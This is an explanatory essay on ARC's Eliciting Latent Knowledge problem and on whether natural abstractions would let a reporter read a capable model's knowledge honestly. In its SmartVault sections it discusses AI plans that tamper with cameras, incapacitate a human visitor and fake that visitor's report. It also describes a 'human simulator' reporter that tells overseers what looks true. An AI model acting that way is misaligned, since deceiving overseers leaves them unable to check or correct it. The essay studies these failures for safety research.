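# Are Natural Abstractions Enough to Solve Eliciting Latent Knowledge in Highly Capable AI?

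## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem is to train a system to report honestly what it knows, including facts that the people asking cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), named the problem and gave it its standard form. Latent knowledge is knowledge that a model uses in its internal computation but that does not appear in its output. For example, a model that predicts the weather well may rely on a fact about the atmosphere that nobody trained it to state.

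Some researchers think the hardest form of this problem may never come up. One reason is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that very different learners settle on much the same concepts. Whether shared concepts would be enough to avoid the hardest form depends on what makes it difficult, which ARC's report explains with a story about a diamond.

### The vault and the diamond

The diamond sits in a building, the SmartVault, that is full of sensors and actuators such as locks and motors. Its owner can watch the room through a camera, but she cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system does it for her. The system is built around a learned model called the predictor, which takes in the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would record if the system took them. A search procedure tries many candidate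 sequences and picks one whose predicted video people would rate as good.

People can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many others are far too complicated, and people can judge them only by the predicted result. This is a problem because a plan that protects the diamond and a plan that swaps it for a convincing fake lead to the same reassuring video. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a cruder example in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The search can pick such a plan even if nothing in the system is hostile, because it selects for what looks good on camera, and successful tampering meets that standard.

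Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but they do not want to depend on this. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat any given set of sensors, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system is already in a bad position. Sending someone to look has the same problem, because a human visitor is one more sensor. In the worst case, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

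The information the owner lacks is, however, already inside the predictor. To predict the video correctly when a plan puts a false image in front of the camera, the predictor has to represent that event somewhere in its computation. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on that information, she could reject every plan for which the answer is no, without needing to understand how the tampering works.

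### Two reporters that agree wherever people can check

To get such answers, ARC adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a later commentary, explains why ARC does not simply train a question-answering system without a predictor. A system that learns only from human answers has no source for answers that humans cannot reach, whereas a predictor learns from sensor data, which no human has to label.

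The obvious way to train the reporter is on questions about situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. For example, a weak AI might run the vault for a while and tamper only in ways that anyone would notice. The designers then hope that the reporter keeps answering honestly when the situations get harder.

To show how this can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the human reason with a Bayes net. This is a graph whose nodes stand for variables, such as whether the diamond is in the room or what the voltage is on a certain wire, and whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Inference means working out the likely values of the unseen nodes from the seen ones. The report concedes that real neural networks are much messier, but argues that a sound training method should still work if a predictor happened to reason this way.

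Let *s* be everything the predictor has inferred about its own nodes, *v* the video it predicts, and *a* the sequence of actions. Two quite different reporters are possible.

The direct translator computes *f*(*s*), where *f* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. Suppose the predictor has a separate node for what occupies each point in space. Then *f* searches these nodes for the diamond and sets the human variable "where the diamond is" to "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the video and the list of actions from *s*, and computes *h*(*v*, *a*), the inference a person would make after watching the video and reading the list.

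The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* includes a table comparing the two reporters on a diamond that is safe and on one that only looks safe. The comparison below adds two cases in which the theft is clearly visible, and shows how each reporter answers the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
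|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | The diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief carries it off in full view | An empty pedestal | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief tapes a photograph over the lens, crookedly | The edge of a photograph | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A plan replaces it with a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first three rows can supply reliable training data. On those rows *f*(*s*) and *h*(*v*, *a*) are equal, so both reporters have the same loss, or training error. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower the loss, so the data gives it no basis for selecting one reporter over the other. The owner needs the right answer in the fourth row, which the data cannot cover.

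Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If a labeller misses a subtle trick and writes "yes" where the truth is "no", the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the direct translator. ARC mostly sets this aside, arguing that careful labelling can reduce errors and that the problem remains even with perfect labels.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the human simulator is a reporter that works out answers for itself from the footage instead of reading them off the predictor. It need not aim to please people, and reasoning as humans do is only one way it could reach its answers. On this view, the difficulty lies in the reporter's structure. The reporter gives the wrong answer in the fourth row because it never uses the part of the predictor that carries the right one.

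### Builders, breakers and the worst case

ARC works on the problem through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker then describes a scenario in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how the humans produce their labels. The builder describes the honest reporter that training should produce in that scenario, and the breaker responds with a bad reporter that would do just as well in training. The builder may object that the scenario is inconsistent or implausible. If the objection fails, the builder has to find a new strategy. The breaker does not have to show that the scenario is likely, but the bad reporter's answer must be unambiguously wrong.

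The table above shows the first round. In the second, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool a second person who is watching. The operator knows what she did, so she supplies the labels, and a reporter that imitates the watcher makes errors that her labels expose. The breaker responds with a reporter that draws the best inferences possible using human concepts. Suppose a person might think of exploiting any of a hundred software flaws. The operator used number 9, but the watcher considered only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that checks all hundred will match the operator's labels, but it will miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human understands.

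The builder could then use AI assistants to speed up science until people do understand such facts. The breaker replies that gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process of inquiry that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second might well take much more computation to train. That would be a problem because ARC wants a competitive solution, one that needs only slightly more computation than training the system without any safeguard. Developers would have a reason to skip a method that needed much more.

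So the builder finally proposes letting an optimiser search for the change to the human model of the world that yields the best predictions. People would then adopt the improved model and use it to produce labels. The breaker points out that the best model may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People using it could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

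A builder who wants to win this game outright has to solve worst-case ELK, which requires a method that works however training shapes the predictor internally. Christiano had described the same standard more generally in *My research methodology*. He looks for algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in serious misalignment, whatever turns out to be true of neural networks.

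ARC sets such a high standard mainly because it fears that a method which works on systems of roughly human ability will stop working soon afterwards, with too little time to find another. Such failures may also be hard to study, or even to notice, until the danger is close. A more practical reason is that researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. But the standard rules out methods that might have worked for every system anyone goes on to build, and Astral Codex Ten remarks that many of the breaker's stories will strike readers as speculative or nitpicking, which ARC admits. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, describes how the organisation's work has since moved somewhat away from the vault problem, towards methods that analyse a model itself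 to estimate how often it will fail catastrophically.

### When the concepts do not line up

The last round of the game ended in what ARC calls an ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of concepts and variables that a mind or model uses to represent the world. A mismatch occurs when the predictor's concepts do not correspond to human ones. Ontology identification is the task of finding where and in what form a model represents human concepts.

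The standard example of a mismatch between an AI's concepts and ours is a system that models a room as atoms while its owner thinks of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues use this example because it is simple, and do not think it very likely. A system might instead predict society using unfamiliar high-level principles, without ever representing what any individual person believes or wants. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's internal variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not even look like concepts to a human reader. They cite large language models, in which researchers can recognise some of the structure but cannot make sense of much of the rest. They also accept that such models may use mostly human concepts that nobody has located yet.

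The owner's question can still have a right answer despite a mismatch. ARC's competition announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, assumes that the human's model and the predictor's model reflect the same reality, and therefore that some map between them exists. But nobody knows how to specify that map, and searching for any map that fits the labels may find the human simulator instead.

One of the report's appendices makes this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while the humans in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. From these totals the humans have worked out a theory of objects. For example, one type has size 5 and drifts diagonally, and another has size 13 and moves in a straight line at twice the speed.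 To tell whether an object of the first type is present, the direct translator must contain the exact pattern of cells for such an object and look for it in the predictor's grid. The human simulator needs only the humans' own rules for how objects behave.

As objects get bigger, the description of the direct translator grows in proportion to the number of cells in an object, while the rules for objects grow more slowly. Past some size, this honest reporter is the more complicated of the two, and on ARC's assumptions it also takes longer to run. A training method that favours simple or fast reporters would then favour the wrong one, even though the correct answer is as definite as before.

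This is why the simple proposals fail when the model's concepts don't match people's. Better labels don't help if people lack the concepts to express the truth, nor does a preference for simplicity if translating the model's concepts into human ones is complex. Christiano and colleagues, who posed ELK, were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They expected much of the rest to come from predictors that themselves learn or plan while computing an answer.

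### What it takes for a model to "know" something

All of this assumes that a predictor can know something and fail to report it. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and do not expect one before someone solves the problem. Instead, they list signs that, if all present, make a strong case that the model knew a better answer than the one it gave.

Some of the signs concern the question, which should be clearly about something in the outside world, such as the diamond, and unambiguous both in this case and in the relevant training examples. The model's answer should be very different from the better answer. The thing in question should have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model should fully understand how people use the relevant words, well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases, and it should answer correctly where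 people can judge the truth for themselves.

The remaining signs concern the computation. The thing must matter to the model's task, so that if it had been different, the best output would have been different too. Some feature of the computation must reliably track it, and that tracking must be part of why the model does well. Finally, on the particular input under discussion, that same feature must cause the model's output to score better in the real world than it would in a world where the answer the model gave was the better one.

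In the vault, a predictor that correctly forecasts footage of a fake diamond because it has computed the effect of the swap shows all of these signs. The feature can be anything from a single neuron that switches on when the diamond is present to a complicated function of millions of internal values. So by this test, a model can know where the diamond is without containing anything a person would recognise as the concept of a diamond.

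ARC also limits the kind of question it wants answered. In what it calls narrow elicitation, the questions already make sense to the person asking, and the right answer would be obvious to someone who saw the whole situation. For example, a system might represent the world as constantly changing physical fields, and its model may contain no lasting object such as a chair. If someone asks it whether this is the chair that stood here a minute ago, it should still say yes if nobody has touched the chair. It would be clearly wrong to say that nothing has happened if somebody has replaced the chair with a carefully chosen copy. The system does not have to teach anyone new physics or settle philosophical puzzles about borderline cases.

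### What would count as enough

Here, a predictor is highly capable if it knows the answers to important questions whose answers its overseers cannot check, even with care. Whether a system meets this definition depends on its overseers as well as the system itself, and a system may meet it in one field long before it does in another.

Mathematics offers a current example of a milder problem, in which users cannot readily check what a model produces. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that some of the papers are incomprehensible even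 to experts. Researchers told reporters that checking the whole set could take years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*. None of this shows that the model knew about its errors and failed to report them. Mathematics is also an easier case, because OpenAI released many of the proofs in a form that a computer can verify step by step. But a mathematician reading one of the other papers would want to ask the model which steps it has reason to doubt, and to be able to rely on the answer.

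Solving ELK, in ARC's sense, means finding a way to train a model so that it never gives an answer it unambiguously knows is worse than another. The model must also do its original job about as well as before and take similar resources to train and run. The worst-case version requires this for every predictor that training might produce, while a more modest version requires it only for the highly capable predictors that people actually build. Natural abstractions would be enough if, assuming the hypothesis is true, ordinary training on questions people can label produced an honest reporter, without any new technique to prevent it from producing a human simulator instead.

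The two versions call for different kinds of evidence. Christiano and colleagues describe optimists who believe that ELK will prove easy even for arbitrarily intelligent systems, and that the ontology counterexample "will never really come up". These optimists are not offering a method that copes with a predictor whose concepts are alien. They are making a prediction about which predictors training produces, and the prediction could be right even if nobody ever finds such a method. A worst-case method, if someone did find one, would work whether or not the prediction was right. (Other optimists expect people to get by with weaker systems until those systems can help with alignment, which leaves the question about highly capable ones where it was.)

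Anyone who relies on the prediction needs it to hold for the particular system they use, which may not exist yet. If the prediction failed for that system, its overseers could not tell from its answers, because a human simulator passes every test they can grade.

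## What the natural abstraction hypothesis says

The natural abstraction hypothesis is one reason to believe the optimists' prediction. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, set it out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which also announced a project to build the tools needed to test it. He starts by observing that people care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about the positions of particles. If an AI system's model of the world also contains trees, a question about a tree can at least refer to something in that model.

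In this literature, an abstraction is a summary of part of the world that discards most of the detail and keeps what helps predict other things. For example, an engineer designing a circuit treats a resistor as a component that obeys V = IR (voltage equals current times resistance) and ignores how its molecules move. An abstraction is natural if many different kinds of learner would come to use it.

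### Three claims under one name

The hypothesis joins three claims, which Wentworth labels abstractability, convergence and human-compatibility.

| Claim | Content | Kind | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For many parts of the physical world, a short summary holds everything relevant to predicting what happens far away | Empirical | Simulate a system in detail and measure how long the summary has to be |
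| Convergence | A wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries | Mostly mathematical | Prove which learners find which summaries, and train varied models to check |
| Human-compatibility | These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language | Empirical | Compare the summaries with human concepts |

Convergence counts as mostly mathematical because Wentworth hopes to prove theorems about which learners acquire which abstractions in which environments. When he announced the project, he did not know what those theorems should be and expected experiments to help him find them. Convergence is a claim about systems' internal structure, so two systems that made identical predictions using quite different concepts would be evidence against it.

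The three claims can fail separately. The world might allow short summaries but each learner might find different ones, or AI systems might converge on shared concepts that differ from ours. The vault's owner needs all three claims to hold, at least for the concept of a diamond.

Abstractability has the most familiar support. Suppose early scientists are timing a sled as it slides down a hill. Billions of things could affect its speed, from the weight of the sled to the phase of the moon, but controlling perhaps a dozen of them is enough to get the same speed every time. In a short summary of the idea, Wentworth adds that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work. He also tested a large random network of variables with simple linear relations between them. For two distant regions of 110 variables each, between 3 and 10 numbers captured nearly all the information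 one region contained about the other. This result supports abstractability but not human-compatibility, since nobody has everyday concepts for pieces of a random network.

Convergence does not require every mind to hold every natural concept. People on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, but they would soon acquire one if they moved somewhere cold. Wentworth claims that the set of available concepts is roughly discrete, so that no other natural concept lies arbitrarily close to the concept of a tree. A learner observing a spinning gear, for example, could track its speed of rotation and its temperature, or some mixture of them, such as the speed squared times the temperature. Changing the powers slightly gives another mixture, so the possible mixtures form a continuum. If learners chose freely from it, two of them would almost never choose the same quantity, but the hypothesis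 predicts that they will track speed and temperature.

Language gives some evidence for this. A listener can usually work out what a new word means from a few examples, which would be impossible if there were as many candidate meanings as arrangements of particles. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes the same point about babies, who must have done nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear the word. But babies and their parents have very similar brains, so this is weak evidence about machines. The paper also cites similarities between trained neural networks, which are more relevant.

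One exception that matters for highly capable systems is that some natural summaries, such as the full range of DNA sequences typical of trees, are too long for a human mind. People can refer to that summary and reason about it without computing it. Wentworth expects that a person could learn most of the unfamiliar concepts AI systems use, but only until those systems have enough hardware to use abstractions that do not fit in a human brain.

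### One natural concept or several useful ones

In a comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Maxwell distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique abstraction hypothesis". Under the first, good short summaries of a phenomenon exist, but there may be several. Under the second, there is only one, so people and AI systems would end up with the same concepts. Maxwell pointed out that the success of science supports the useful version, which is weaker than the unique version that alignment researchers would most like to have.

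Maxwell accepts only the useful version. He argues that if each phenomenon had a single natural theory, it would be hard to explain why competing schools persist within a science. He is still optimistic, because he thinks an AI system could gather enough useful abstractions to include ours, and that the collection would be small enough for people to search.

Another comment on the post describes how people with the same kind of brain, looking at the same ocean, used different concepts. Traditional Polynesian navigators travelling between two islands would picture a third island and track its position against the stars. The third island was sometimes imaginary, so it could not have been an emergency refuge, as some Western anthropologists thought. The navigators found it very hard to see what a bird's-eye map was supposed to represent.

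Wentworth responds to cases like this by arguing that tools and values affect which concepts people choose, but not which concepts are available. He compares this to clustering points on a chart. If the points form six clumps arranged in two rows and three columns, one algorithm may find the six clumps, another the two rows, and another the three columns. Their boundaries will differ slightly, but there will be no smooth series of groupings from six clusters down to one.

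This position is close to Maxwell's, because it allows several natural ways to divide the same points. If someone building a reporter found something like the concept of a diamond inside the predictor, they would still have to check that it was the human concept and not a similar one. Maxwell thinks this check is important and probably feasible.

The hypothesis is also more plausible for some concepts than for others. A human concept can only be natural if it depends mainly on the thing it describes. That seems likely for trees and much less likely for justice, which may depend heavily on human instincts and their evolutionary history. Wentworth once put the probability that the hypothesis is true and covers the things people care about at about 70%, and he later raised it to at least 85%. He is less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. ARC's question about the diamond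 involves the easier kind of concept, as do most questions about whether a physical object is where it should be.

### Why distance removes detail

Wentworth argues that the same summaries would suit many learners because most information about a system never gets far from it. Suppose some balls bounce around in a closed box without losing energy. Tiny uncertainties about their starting positions grow with every collision, until an observer who once knew roughly where each ball was can no longer tell. The number of balls, the volume of the box and the total energy do not change. Anyone who wants to predict something about the box much later can use only these, whatever their purpose.

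An early result, which he called the telephone theorem, makes part of this precise. It concerns a chain of variables *X*₀, *X*₁, *X*₂ and so on, in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The mutual information between *X*₀ and *X*ₜ, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, cannot rise as *t* increases, because each variable gets its information about *X*₀ only through the one before it. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Far enough along the chain, each step therefore preserves nearly all the information about *X*₀ that has survived to that point.

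If many places hold copies of the same information, an observer can read it from any of them. For example, an observer can work out how fast a spinning gear is turning from the atoms in any small patch of it, but cannot work out the exact velocity of one particular atom from a patch on the other side. Wentworth later treated this redundancy as the mark of a natural abstraction.

The gas in a container also suggests why the same might be true of minds far more capable than ours. Someone trying to predict the speed of one particular particle a long time from now can improve her prediction by learning physics, until she is using the standard statistical distribution for a gas with that average energy. After that, more intelligence brings no improvement until she can simulate every collision from almost perfect knowledge of the starting state. A system could be far more capable than any human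 and still be unable to do this, so it would use energy as its summary just as we do. It is much less clear whether predictions about windows or diamonds plateau in this way.

### Natural latents and the coin

Wentworth and Lorell now state the idea in terms of latent variables, which are quantities that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose a model divides its observations into two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and explains them with a latent *L*. *L* is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions.

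The condition they call mediation is that the parts are independent given the latent:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *L*) = P(*X*₁ | *L*) × P(*X*₂ | *L*)

Anyone who knows *L* learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. The redundancy condition is that the latent *L* can be worked out from either part alone, so that *L* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. With two parts, this is the same as being able to recover the latent when either part is missing. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Two well-separated chunks have the same temperature, so an observer can work it out from either one, and once she knows it, she learns nothing about the motions in one chunk from the motions in the other.

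Coin flips give a numerical example of the conditions. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, the probability of heads. The flips are not independent for her, because a long run of heads suggests that the coin favours heads and changes what she expects next. Once she knows the bias, she learns nothing about future flips from past ones, so mediation holds exactly.

Now suppose *k* of the flips are heads, so she estimates the bias as *k*/1,000. If she leaves out one flip, the estimate becomes *k*/999 if that flip was tails and (*k* − 1)/999 if it was heads. The estimate changes by *k*/999,000 in the first case and (1,000 − *k*)/999,000 in the second, and neither change can exceed 0.001. With 600 heads, for example, the estimate moves from 0.6 to about 0.6006 or 0.5996. She can recover the bias almost equally well whichever flip is missing.

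But when there are many parts, the formal definition requires that she be able to recover it from a single flip, which she cannot do. Two single flips have no exact natural latent, because each can come up heads whatever the other does, so no informative quantity can be determined from each flip alone. Using bigger parts helps. For a die rolled 1,000 times, Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other, since each half gives approximately the same estimate. With a coin, an estimate from 500 flips is typically off by about 0.02, so each half gives the bias only to roughly one decimal place. This kind of imprecision is why nearly all interesting natural latents are approximate.

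### When one agent's concepts are a function of another's

Two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal workings, a problem that Wentworth and Lorell take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Alice does not know what latent Bob uses, but she wants to be sure that hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out the value of hers.

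Their main tool is a theorem that any latent *M* satisfying mediation must determine any latent *R* satisfying redundancy. Redundancy means that each part of the observations determines *R*, so computing *R* from *X*₁ gives the same answer as computing it from *X*₂. Mediation means that the parts are independent given *M*, so the two computed values are also independent given *M*. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they do not vary, so *R* has a single fixed value given *M*.

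Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, it satisfies redundancy. Bob's latent satisfies mediation by assumption, so it determines hers. For the converse, suppose Bob uses *X*₁ itself as his latent. This is allowed because *X*₂ can't be correlated with *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if *X*₁ alone determines it. The same argument applies to *X*₂, so the guarantee requires her latent to be natural. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different descriptions.

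If Alice is the vault's owner and Bob is the predictor, only her concept of the diamond has to be natural. The predictor's own variables can be as strange as they like, provided they explain how the parts are related. That makes this a stronger result than one might expect, but it depends on several assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables *X*₁ and *X*₂. They may disagree about everything else.
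- They agree on how to divide those observables into parts.
- Each agent's latents account for all the dependence between the parts.
- A natural latent over those parts exists. An exact one exists only if some quantity has a value that both parts fix, and the parts are independent once that value is known.

Agreement about the observables is the hardest of these conditions to meet when the predictor is highly capable, because it can predict things that people cannot. The owner and the predictor may agree about how the diamond looks from two sides on an ordinary day, and the theorem could then apply to her concept of a diamond. But they will not agree about footage that depends on a trick she has never imagined.

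The theorem still holds when its conditions are only approximately met. In Wentworth and Lorell's second coin example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000. She starts out thinking that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The two batches nearly always have the same majority result, so knowing one result leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The batches are independent given the bias, so the theorem implies that the bias also nearly determines the majority result, leaving at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

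That figure is an average, and most of the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of a half. For those coins, the majority is close to a guess. Similarly, a translation between two agents could be excellent on average but useless in a small class of cases. Successful tampering might be such a class in the vault example.

Even an exact guarantee would establish only that some function maps the predictor's latents to the owner's concept. It would not limit how complicated that function is, and ARC had already assumed that some map exists. Wentworth and Lorell say agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

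### Objections to the mathematics

Some of the strongest criticism of this work concerned theorems that predate natural latents. Wentworth had defined redundant information by resampling, in which a variable is chosen at random and given a new value drawn conditional on the values of all the others, and this is repeated until the results settle down. Any information about the original values that survives must have been present in more than one variable. He then claimed that whatever one part of a system reveals about distant parts is a function of this surviving information.

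Critics found that the result worked only for infinitely many variables and had no useful version for finitely many. There are only finitely many windows in the world, so a theorem of this kind cannot explain why anyone has the concept of a window. Wentworth agreed that he needed finite approximations, and later said they were harder than he had expected. The 2025 theorem largely answers this objection, since it needs only two variables and has explicit error bounds. The bounds get worse as the number of parts grows, which is another reason to group observations into a few large parts.

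A further criticism was that the mathematics assumed what it was supposed to explain. One of Wentworth's theorems, which generalises the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem in statistics, assumes that a short summary of a large data set captures everything the data reveals about some hidden parameters. It then derives that most of the data must follow a simple family of distributions. But the existence of a short summary is what needed explaining. Wentworth accepted that this was a large gap, and a proof he had hoped would connect the theorem to redundancy turned out to be wrong. The newer work does not close the gap, because it shows what follows if a natural latent exists but not how often one does.

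The choice of variables raises a similar difficulty, because whether information counts as redundant depends on how one divides the world into parts. Wentworth replies that physics supplies a preferred division, because causes act locally, and no sensible description would mix the states of five distant patches of space. His critics were not convinced. Physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which is reasonable even though it mixes variables from everywhere in the group. Wentworth and Lorell deal with the problem by assuming that the agents agree on a division. Nobody has shown that this assumption holds for a person and a neural network, though it probably holds for two people looking at a room.

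A commenter on an earlier online post, also called *Natural Latents*, complains of a different kind of circularity, that the account starts from the fact that dogs are things and works backwards to a definition that includes them. The commenter prefers the way thermodynamics developed, because people first observed that heat moves things and later analyzed entropy, without starting from the answer. The commenter concedes that some dependence on our own concepts is probably unavoidable, but the complaint counts against treating a successful definition of familiar objects as independent evidence that they are natural.

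The theorems also have little bearing on learning. They assume that Alice and Bob have already found the right probabilities, and the proof doesn't depend on how much data or computation that took. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons, which they present as intuitions, to expect real learners to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that makes the parts independent, so a system with limited capacity would tend to use it when predicting one part from another. It is also the largest variable that every part determines, so a system that has to cope with unreliable inputs would tend to track it. The case for convergence was supposed to be mathematical, but it still rests mostly on an argument about what learners ought to find useful.

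The theorems also do not show how a network would encode a natural latent. Wentworth accepted this criticism too and made addressing it a priority. This gap matters for ontology identification because a proof that a network contains the information does not show where in the network to find it.

### Concepts and the observer

Harwood makes a more basic objection in *Abstractions are not Natural*. He argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because of what they have in common, and hardly at all because of the world. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. Someone who has never seen a laptop will have no concept of one. Defenders of the hypothesis can account for both cases by requiring similar senses and surroundings, but Harwood thinks they will have to keep adding conditions like these.

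He illustrates this with a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor around the grid, can flip the colour of the pixel under it, and scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. A program could play perfectly from a list of instructions for every pixel, without using any abstraction. If training penalised long programs, a learner would probably find a shorter one that treats the top half and the bottom half as two categories. So whether the abstraction appears depends on pressure to save memory.

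Goals can have the same effect. Suppose two learners have identical senses and face the same pressure to be brief. One scores points as before, while the other scores points for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the central square. Harwood expects the first to divide the grid into top and bottom, and the second to divide it into edge and centre. He says that if the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

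Wentworth replied that the hypothesis needs only one of these conditions, a mostly shared environment. Different senses delay convergence but don't prevent it. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He said that a failure to converge across different goals and constraints is exactly the kind of result that would refute him. He does require that the goals and the environment reward fairly general abilities, and that the system acquires them. A narrow system may use only a few natural abstractions, while a fully general one must be able to use nearly all of them.

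This responds well to the pixel game example, because that game rewards only one narrow skill. It also makes the hypothesis easier to test, because a general system that persistently lacked some ordinary human concept would count against it. It implies that more capable systems should share more of our concepts, which is encouraging for anyone worried about highly capable AI.

But Wentworth says only that modelling the world without natural abstractions takes far more memory and computing power, not that it is impossible. Harwood's first program, which has an instruction for every pixel, therefore remains somewhat relevant, since a system with more of those resources has less need for a compact model. The argument about particle 57 suggests that extra resources would make little difference for a gas. Nobody has a comparable argument for ordinary objects, and some critics expect that a definition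 loose enough to include windows would also include a great many other natural abstractions. Which of them a mind used would then depend heavily on its architecture, training and goals.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a more modest claim that fits this possibility, modelled on convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but came to look alike because they faced similar pressures in similar surroundings. Learners might converge on the same concepts for the same reason. The convergence would be real and useful, but it could break down under a different architecture, a different kind of training or stronger optimisation. If that is right, finding human concepts in today's networks is good evidence about future systems only to the extent that people build and train them in similar ways.

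## How shared concepts would make honest reporting easier

Even modest convergence would matter for ELK if it covered concepts as ordinary as "diamond". ARC's hard cases involve a predictor whose variables are so unlike ours that an honest reporter is bigger and slower than a human simulator. If the predictor already has a variable for the diamond, an honest reporter only has to find and read it.

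Several people have made this argument. Wentworth considers ELK one of the main uses of his theory, because searching a predictor for natural abstractions should turn up the parts of its model that people can recognise. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, suggested that even if nobody can solve ELK in the worst case, the complexity of direct translators might be bounded in practice because real predictors' ontologies are not so different from ours. He thought this most plausible for language models, since the text they learn from is full of human concepts. He later came to doubt that it would remain true as models grew more capable. *Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions*, a project proposal for the philanthropic Future Fund, also argues that the hypothesis would bound the difficulty of translation. It adds that large language models would learn faithful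 models of human values, which is more than the vault's owner needs.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false.

| Premise | What happens if it is false | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The predictor has our concept | The reporter has to build the concept out of unfamiliar parts | "Whether learned concepts converge, and whether they converge on human ones" |
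| 2. Sharing the concept makes the direct translator cheap and findable | The concept is there, but training cannot reach it at an acceptable cost | Below |
| 3. The way a reporter is chosen then picks that translator | Training produces a human simulator anyway | "Why a shared concept does not by itself pick out the honest reporter" |
| 4. All this still holds at high capability | The method fails when overseers can no longer check the answers | "Whether shared concepts settle how the difficulty changes with capability" |

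The Future Fund proposal calls for research on whether models have human concepts and how this changes with model size. It also calls for experiments in toy environments to test whether training favours human simulators. These experiments would be unnecessary if a shared concept guaranteed an honest reporter.

### What a shared concept saves

Suppose a predictor stores the diamond's position as three coordinates. A reporter can determine whether the diamond is on the pedestal by checking each coordinate against a lower and an upper limit, which takes six numbers. It also has to specify which three variables to read. Picking one variable out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion, so picking three takes about 120. If the predictor becomes a thousand times larger, each choice takes only 10 more bits. A shared concept can therefore bound the size of the direct translator,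 because the instructions for finding the diamond hardly change even if the predictor grows enormously.

If the predictor tracks only atoms, the reporter has to contain a definition of a diamond in terms of atoms and look for whatever fits it. The definition is fairly short, since each carbon atom bonds to four others in a pattern that repeats throughout the stone. Applying it takes more work, because a one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, and the reporter has to pick them out from everything else in the room.

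Most of what people ask about has no such repeating pattern. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that must report how many people are in the room. Each layer between the predictor's physics and ours, from rigid objects through molecules and atoms down to fields, may make the translation longer. They see no obvious limit on how complex the translation could become, though they concede that this particular example has one, because the physical world is finitely complex.

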